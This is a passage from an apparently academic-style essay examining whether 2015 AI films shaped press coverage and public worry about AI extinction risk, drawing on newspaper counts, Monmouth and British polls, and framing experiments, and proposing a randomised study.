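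A proper test would need a much larger corpus. Judging from the sample, the five newspapers together published perhaps 130 to 150 articles mentioning AI in 2015, about a dozen a month. If threat was the main topic of one in twelve, as it was over the whole decade, they published about one such article a month, which is too few to detect a film's effect.

There is no monthly count of risk articles that includes entertainment sites, technology sites and British newspapers. Fast and Horvitz retrieved their articles day by day, so their method could produce a monthly series for The New York Times with little extra work, though the numbers would be small. Media Cloud, an open archive of online news, is a more promising source because it covers many smaller outlets. Google Trends measures what people search for, so it would provide evidence of reach rather than of editors' decisions, and searches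 for *Ex Machina* would hide any interest in the warnings unless the search terms were chosen carefully.

### What gives editors a peg now

AI laboratories were already giving reporters events to build stories around before the run of films ended. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo* compares how the Chinese and American press covered the match. Like a film release, a match offers reporters a date fixed in advance, pictures and a human star, but it also has an uncertain result and involves a real machine.

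Accidents and scandals also prompted coverage. Ouchchy and colleagues suggest that a fatal crash in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot increased public concern about AI, and that coverage of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that misused Facebook data, may explain some of the jump in 2018. They consider these explanations likely but didn't test them. Company announcements were the most common prompt in Britain by 2018, if nearly 60% of articles were tied to them, which leaves just over 40% for films, politics, accidents and academic research.

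After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, a product could hold editors' attention for months. Roe and Perkins, in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British headlines on AI and ChatGPT from January to May 2023. They found that the coverage was sometimes paradoxical, swinging between promise and danger. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Many readers had seen the institute's January 2015 letter illustrated with pictures from *I, Robot* and *Terminator*, whereas the 2023 letter was about software that millions of those readers had used.

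Headlines may also have become more negative. *The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 paper on why people hold back from using AI, cites a large study of headlines around the world. Most were neutral, but more were negative than positive, and outlets in richer countries framed AI negatively in about 24% of headlines. This doesn't necessarily contradict the older findings, because headlines can be harsher than their articles, as many were in 2015.

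These studies can't show how rare it has become for a film to prompt an article about AI. Roe and Perkins sorted headlines by theme, not by what had prompted them, and they chose a period and a subject dominated by one product. Repeating the Reuters Institute's count of what each article was tied to, with a separate category for films, would measure this directly. Films still prompt some articles about AI, such as the tributes on *Ex Machina*'s tenth anniversary. But when BroBible interviewed Garland in 2025, he was available because he had a film to promote, and a new ChatGPT capability prompted the question that brought up AI.

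## What surveys and experiments show

Article counts show what newspapers printed, but readers may have ignored it or already believed it. The best poll from 2014–2016 found that a large minority of Americans worried about AI ending the human race, and that people who had heard a lot about AI were no more worried than people who had heard nothing. Later experiments show that warnings can shift opinion slightly, at least just after people read them, but nobody seems to have tested a warning paired with a film.

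### What Americans said in April 2015

The Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015. *Chappie* had opened almost four weeks earlier, and *Ex Machina* would open in the United States eight days after the last call. Interviewers asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried, 28% somewhat worried, 28% not too worried and 27% not at all worried. The margin of error was about three points.

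Although 44% were worried, only 12% said they had heard a lot about recent developments in AI. Just over half had heard a little, and 35% nothing. Worry barely differed between these groups, at 44% among people who had heard a lot, 42% among those who had heard a little and 47% among those who had heard nothing. These figures imply that more than a third of the worried people had heard nothing about recent developments, so their worry probably didn't come from a feature on Ultron that quoted Musk.

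This doesn't prove that the coverage had no effect. Only about 120 people had heard a lot, so the sampling error for that group is roughly nine points either way. Differences in education could also have hidden an effect. College graduates were more likely than people with a high-school education or less to have heard a lot (21% against 8%), and much less likely to be worried (28% against 54%). Among people with the same education, those who had heard more might have been more worried, even if the totals didn't show it. Monmouth's published tables don't break down worry by both education and how much people had heard.

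The interview may also have made people more worried. Interviewers had already described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which is closer to Ava than to Bostrom's calculator of pi. They had also just asked about armed drones that decide which buildings to attack and machines that make safety decisions at nuclear power plants. But more people thought self-driven delivery trucks were a bad idea (67%) than armed drones (54%), so they weren't simply objecting to whatever sounded most like a film.

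Monmouth had no earlier figure for its question about human existence. It could compare only a broader question, whether AI would do more harm or more good, which the firm Cambridge Reports had asked in 1987. Americans were already pessimistic then, long before *Transcendence*, with 39% expecting more harm and 20% more good. In 2015, 42% expected more harm, a rise that could be sampling error. The share expecting more good fell to 11%, but the drop could have happened at any time in those 28 years.

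### Eight years later

The Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) asked the same questions of 805 adults in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The margin of error was larger this time, at 5.7 points.

| Answer | 1987 | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the term "artificial intelligence" | | 70% | 91% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments | | 12% | 35% |
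| AI would do more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| AI would do more good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | | 54% | 56% |
| Very or somewhat worried about human existence | | 44% | 55% |
| Very worried about human existence | | 16% | 25% |

Worry about human existence rose by eleven points, more than sampling error would easily explain, while answers about harm, jobs and quality of life stayed almost the same. Greater awareness doesn't seem to explain the rise. Awareness nearly tripled, but worry was again about the same among people who had heard a lot and people who had heard little or nothing.

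The age groups also give little support to the idea that more news about AI produced more fear of extinction. Among adults under 35, the share who had heard a lot rose from 12% to 45%, the biggest increase of any age group, but the share who were worried rose only from 42% to 46%. Among people aged 55 and over, it rose from 49% to 61%. The groups are small, so the exact gaps aren't reliable. The two polls were almost eight years apart, so they also can't show when worry rose. It could have been in May 2015, after *Age of Ultron*, or in the last weeks of 2022.

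There are fewer British figures from the film years. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports a British Science Association poll in which 36% of people said that AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity, and 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. The 36% is not directly comparable with Monmouth's 44% because the questions differ, and someone can worry about a threat without being convinced that it exists.

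By 2025 the public knew far more about AI and was, if anything, warier of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to cost jobs, though workers didn't expect to lose their own, and that they thought business and government were doing too little. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which reviews earlier American surveys, notes that concern consistently outweighs excitement and that many people choose a middle option when a survey offers one. In the third wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a third of people reported using chatbots at least once a month, and a growing share expected AI to have a net negative effect on society.

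The main findings of these surveys concern daily life, jobs and trust, not extinction. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 British residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the same survey, *How do people feel about AI* (2025), criticises research that treats AI as a single thing instead of asking about particular uses. The criticism also applies to Monmouth's question, because someone who answered it in 2015 might have been thinking of a drone, a Terminator or a program that trades shares.

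### What people had heard, and where

The closest thing to a measure of the warning's reach is a British survey. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel, weighted to match the population. They asked whether people had come across each of eight short statements, four hopes and four fears, in the media or in conversation. One of the fears, which they called "Uprising," was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us."

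In a survey of British adults in the late 2010s, 44% had heard the idea that machines might overtake people, 45% were concerned about it, and 30% thought it likely to come true, against 16% who thought it unlikely. Only the statements about AI making life easier and about AI replacing people were better known. The survey's wording is close to what Hawking told the BBC but doesn't mention the machines' goals, so the results show how many people had heard the idea but can't show how accurately the warnings reached them.

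The idea was better known among people in the higher social grades (47%) than among those in the lower ones (39%). Cave and colleagues found this surprising because tabloids emphasized the idea so much.

Before showing the statements, Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, 36 wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy", and only 14 mentioned fiction. The works they named included the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (six times) and *The Terminator* (twice), but nobody named *Ex Machina*, *Chappie* or *Age of Ultron*. This is weak evidence against the influence of films, because people can describe AI as a robot without remembering which film gave them the idea. Cave and colleagues recommended that other researchers ask people directly where their ideas about AI came from.

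*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 Americans, chosen to match census figures for age, education and gender. Of these, 560 said they got information about AI from entertainment and 572 from the news, and they could tick both. Asked what AI can do, 624 ticked "replace human jobs" and 228 ticked "take over the world". People who got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world.

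Nader and colleagues did find that people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically had 1.3 times the odds of believing that AI could take over the world. The difference was small. In the published counts, about 24% of those who found the portrayals realistic held this belief, against 19% of those who found them unrealistic. A standard significance test on those two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.19, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The published p-value of 0.005 presumably comes from a test that also included people with no opinion about realism.

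### Why the link doesn't show that films changed minds

Even a large, certain difference wouldn't show that films had caused the belief. Someone who already expects machines to take over may judge *I, Robot* realistic for that reason. Age, education or gender could also affect both answers. In Nader and colleagues' survey, younger, more educated and male respondents were more optimistic about AI, and those groups may also watch different films.

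The absence of a link doesn't show that the films had no effect. Most adults have probably seen a killer robot on a screen, including many who don't count entertainment as a source of information. If nearly everyone has absorbed the same image, a survey has no unexposed group for comparison. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that science fiction's effect on ordinary people is complex and depends heavily on context.

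Nader and colleagues also ran focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas, who watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *Age of Ultron* and other works. One participant thought a doomsday was realistic but would look nothing like the films. They imagined an AI, very clever in one way and extremely stupid in another, that would "accidentally turn the world into ash" while trying to optimise some product. The participant was describing a misspecified goal and explained it by contrast with the films, as Godwin had done with Ultron. But this was one person at a university with a computer science department, who may have read Bostrom.

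### Experiments with frames and pictures

Experiments avoid the problem that people choose what they watch, because the researcher decides at random what each person sees. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer, Paintsil and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing the habit that annoyed researchers most, putting a Terminator picture beside a serious story. The study placed an experiment inside a national online survey. Some people read text that framed AI as social progress, and others read text that framed it as a Pandora's box. The text came with pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or with no picture.

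In an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than those who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures made no difference to opinions about developing, funding or banning AI. This suggests that the robot pictures that newspapers printed beside the open letter did less harm than researchers feared, and that the words mattered more. But the experiment measured support for AI, while the Future of Life Institute's complaint was about accuracy, and a picture can mislead readers about the danger without changing their support.

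An earlier experiment, in the University of Delaware thesis that also counted news frames, found even less. Obozintsev found that people felt more positive about AI when a hopeful frame accompanied a Pandora's box frame, but the frames had no other clear effects on emotions, perceptions or opinions. However, people's written answers suggested that threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment gave them a foundation for understanding AI. The films may therefore have given people a picture of AI before they read the news, and one more article may not have changed it.

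The findings of both experiments apply fairly well to 2015, since the experiments took place before ChatGPT and used short texts much like a news story. But their readers had lived through AlphaGo, voice assistants in the home and several more years of AI coverage.

### Did extinction stories distract from present harms?

The film coverage may have done a different kind of damage if it drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Lanier made this complaint in 2014, and in 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that misguided fears could divert resources. The complaint became much more common after ChatGPT. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contain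 wonderful stories, but that being easy to talk about doesn't make a risk the greatest one.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all on one subject: extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in tone or politics.

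Reading the extinction headlines for a few seconds raised concern about extinction. On a five-point scale of how capable AI was of causing such a catastrophe, the average rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range.

The extinction headlines mostly had no effect on concern about present harms or raised it slightly. In the first experiment, they raised the perceived capability of AI to cause present harms by 0.18 points. One result in the second experiment favoured the distraction claim, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger third experiment repeated the question and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was statistically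 indistinguishable from zero.

People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction. Hoes therefore said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems". The data support her if the claim is only about individual readers' worries. But critics were also concerned about newspaper space, research money and politicians' time, which are all limited. An editor who runs a feature on Skynet has less space to cover biased software, even if readers' worries stay balanced, and headline experiments can't test that effect.

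Hoes announced the result on social media, saying that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, accepted the finding but called the phrase "totally inappropriate". The headlines Hoes had shown people were news items about extinction, not fiction, so the phrase is a small example of the film association outlasting the films.

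The study's findings apply only partly to 2015. Its participants were regular survey-takers from the website Prolific, reading serious headlines at a time when AI was constantly in the news. Headlines in 2015 were often jokes, and many quoted someone famous. Hoes and Gilardi also measured responses straight away. A reader of a *Chappie* feature might have felt the same rise in concern and lost it within days.

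Reach also includes whether people act on their concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication about extinction hasn't produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of the paper's named authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which has an interest in finding messages that work, so the paper's tests need independent replication.

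### How far the results reach back to 2015

Few Americans knew much about AI in 2015, yet only 1% of those Monmouth polled said they didn't know how worried they were about it. Many must have formed an opinion on the spot. Such opinions may be easier to change, and if so, modern experiments would understate the effect a warning could have had in 2015.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people imagine how a distant policy risk could affect them. Its effect on opinions about science funding was small, at 0.16 standard deviations against one comparison group and 0.10 against another, and only the first was statistically significant. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary.) For opinions about the cybersecurity of satellites, the effects were 0.54 and 0.67. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity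 in the preceding two years, and people's ideology better predicted their opinions on it. The researchers call this "consistent" with less settled opinions being easier to change. The comparison can't show more than that, because it covers only two topics, which differ in many other ways.

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, by Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, reports another experiment. In April 2023, when many people had barely used a chatbot, some of its 220 participants had a short conversation with one. The conversation affected people's feelings locally but not their feelings about AI as a whole. If films work in the same way, a viewer might leave *Ex Machina* uneasy about Ava and no more worried about AI. But this is an analogy from a small study of conversations, and watching a two-hour film is a very different experience.

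### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have given people an AI film, or a story about one, together with a warning by Hawking, Musk or Bostrom. Researchers have studied AI films and articles about AI risk separately. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed people either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film, and took measurements at two points in time. They argue that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting, which implies that a robot film might reassure its audience. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey of people's views before and after they read a packet of articles. One group read only about severe, large-scale risks.

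A useful experiment would copy the articles, because far more people could see a headline about *Age of Ultron* and Hawking than would do both things in one evening. Everyone would read a short news story containing the same quotation from Hawking, and the researchers would vary two things at random:

- The news peg. The story would open with a new AI film and a still from it, with a research result such as DeepMind's Atari program, or with no event at all.
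- The reasoning. Half the stories would stop at the quotation, and half would add two sentences explaining how a machine with a misspecified goal could do harm without malice.

Each of the six versions would go to a different group, and a seventh group would read about something unrelated. The researchers would measure worry with Monmouth's question. They would also ask which danger the scientists had in mind, to test whether readers understood the warning. The possible answers would include a machine that comes to hate people and a machine that pursues the wrong goal. A third question, on whether the subject deserves public research money, would identify readers who understood the warning but dismissed it. The researchers would repeat all three questions a few weeks later.

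Comparing the film story with the research story would show whether the film did harm. If readers of the film story chose the hateful machine more often and were less willing to fund research, the researchers' complaint would be right. If the film story did as well as the research story once it included the two explanatory sentences, the problem would be what journalists left out.

The experiment would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found on their five-point scale, assuming that answers vary about as much as they usually do on such scales. The difference between two news pegs is probably smaller than the difference between a warning and no warning. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 1,200 people per group, or 8,400 in all, which is manageable, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that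 over their three experiments.

Finding readers like those of 2015 would be harder. Almost everyone now has an opinion about AI, and many people use it every week. The researchers could recruit people who say they have heard little about AI, but such people are unusual today and may differ from everyone else in other ways. Or they could choose a danger as obscure now as superintelligence was then, perhaps an attack on satellites, and pair a scientist's warning about it with a film on the same subject. That would show how a film affects people's response to an unfamiliar warning, but it would leave out the particular robots that readers in 2015 already had in mind.
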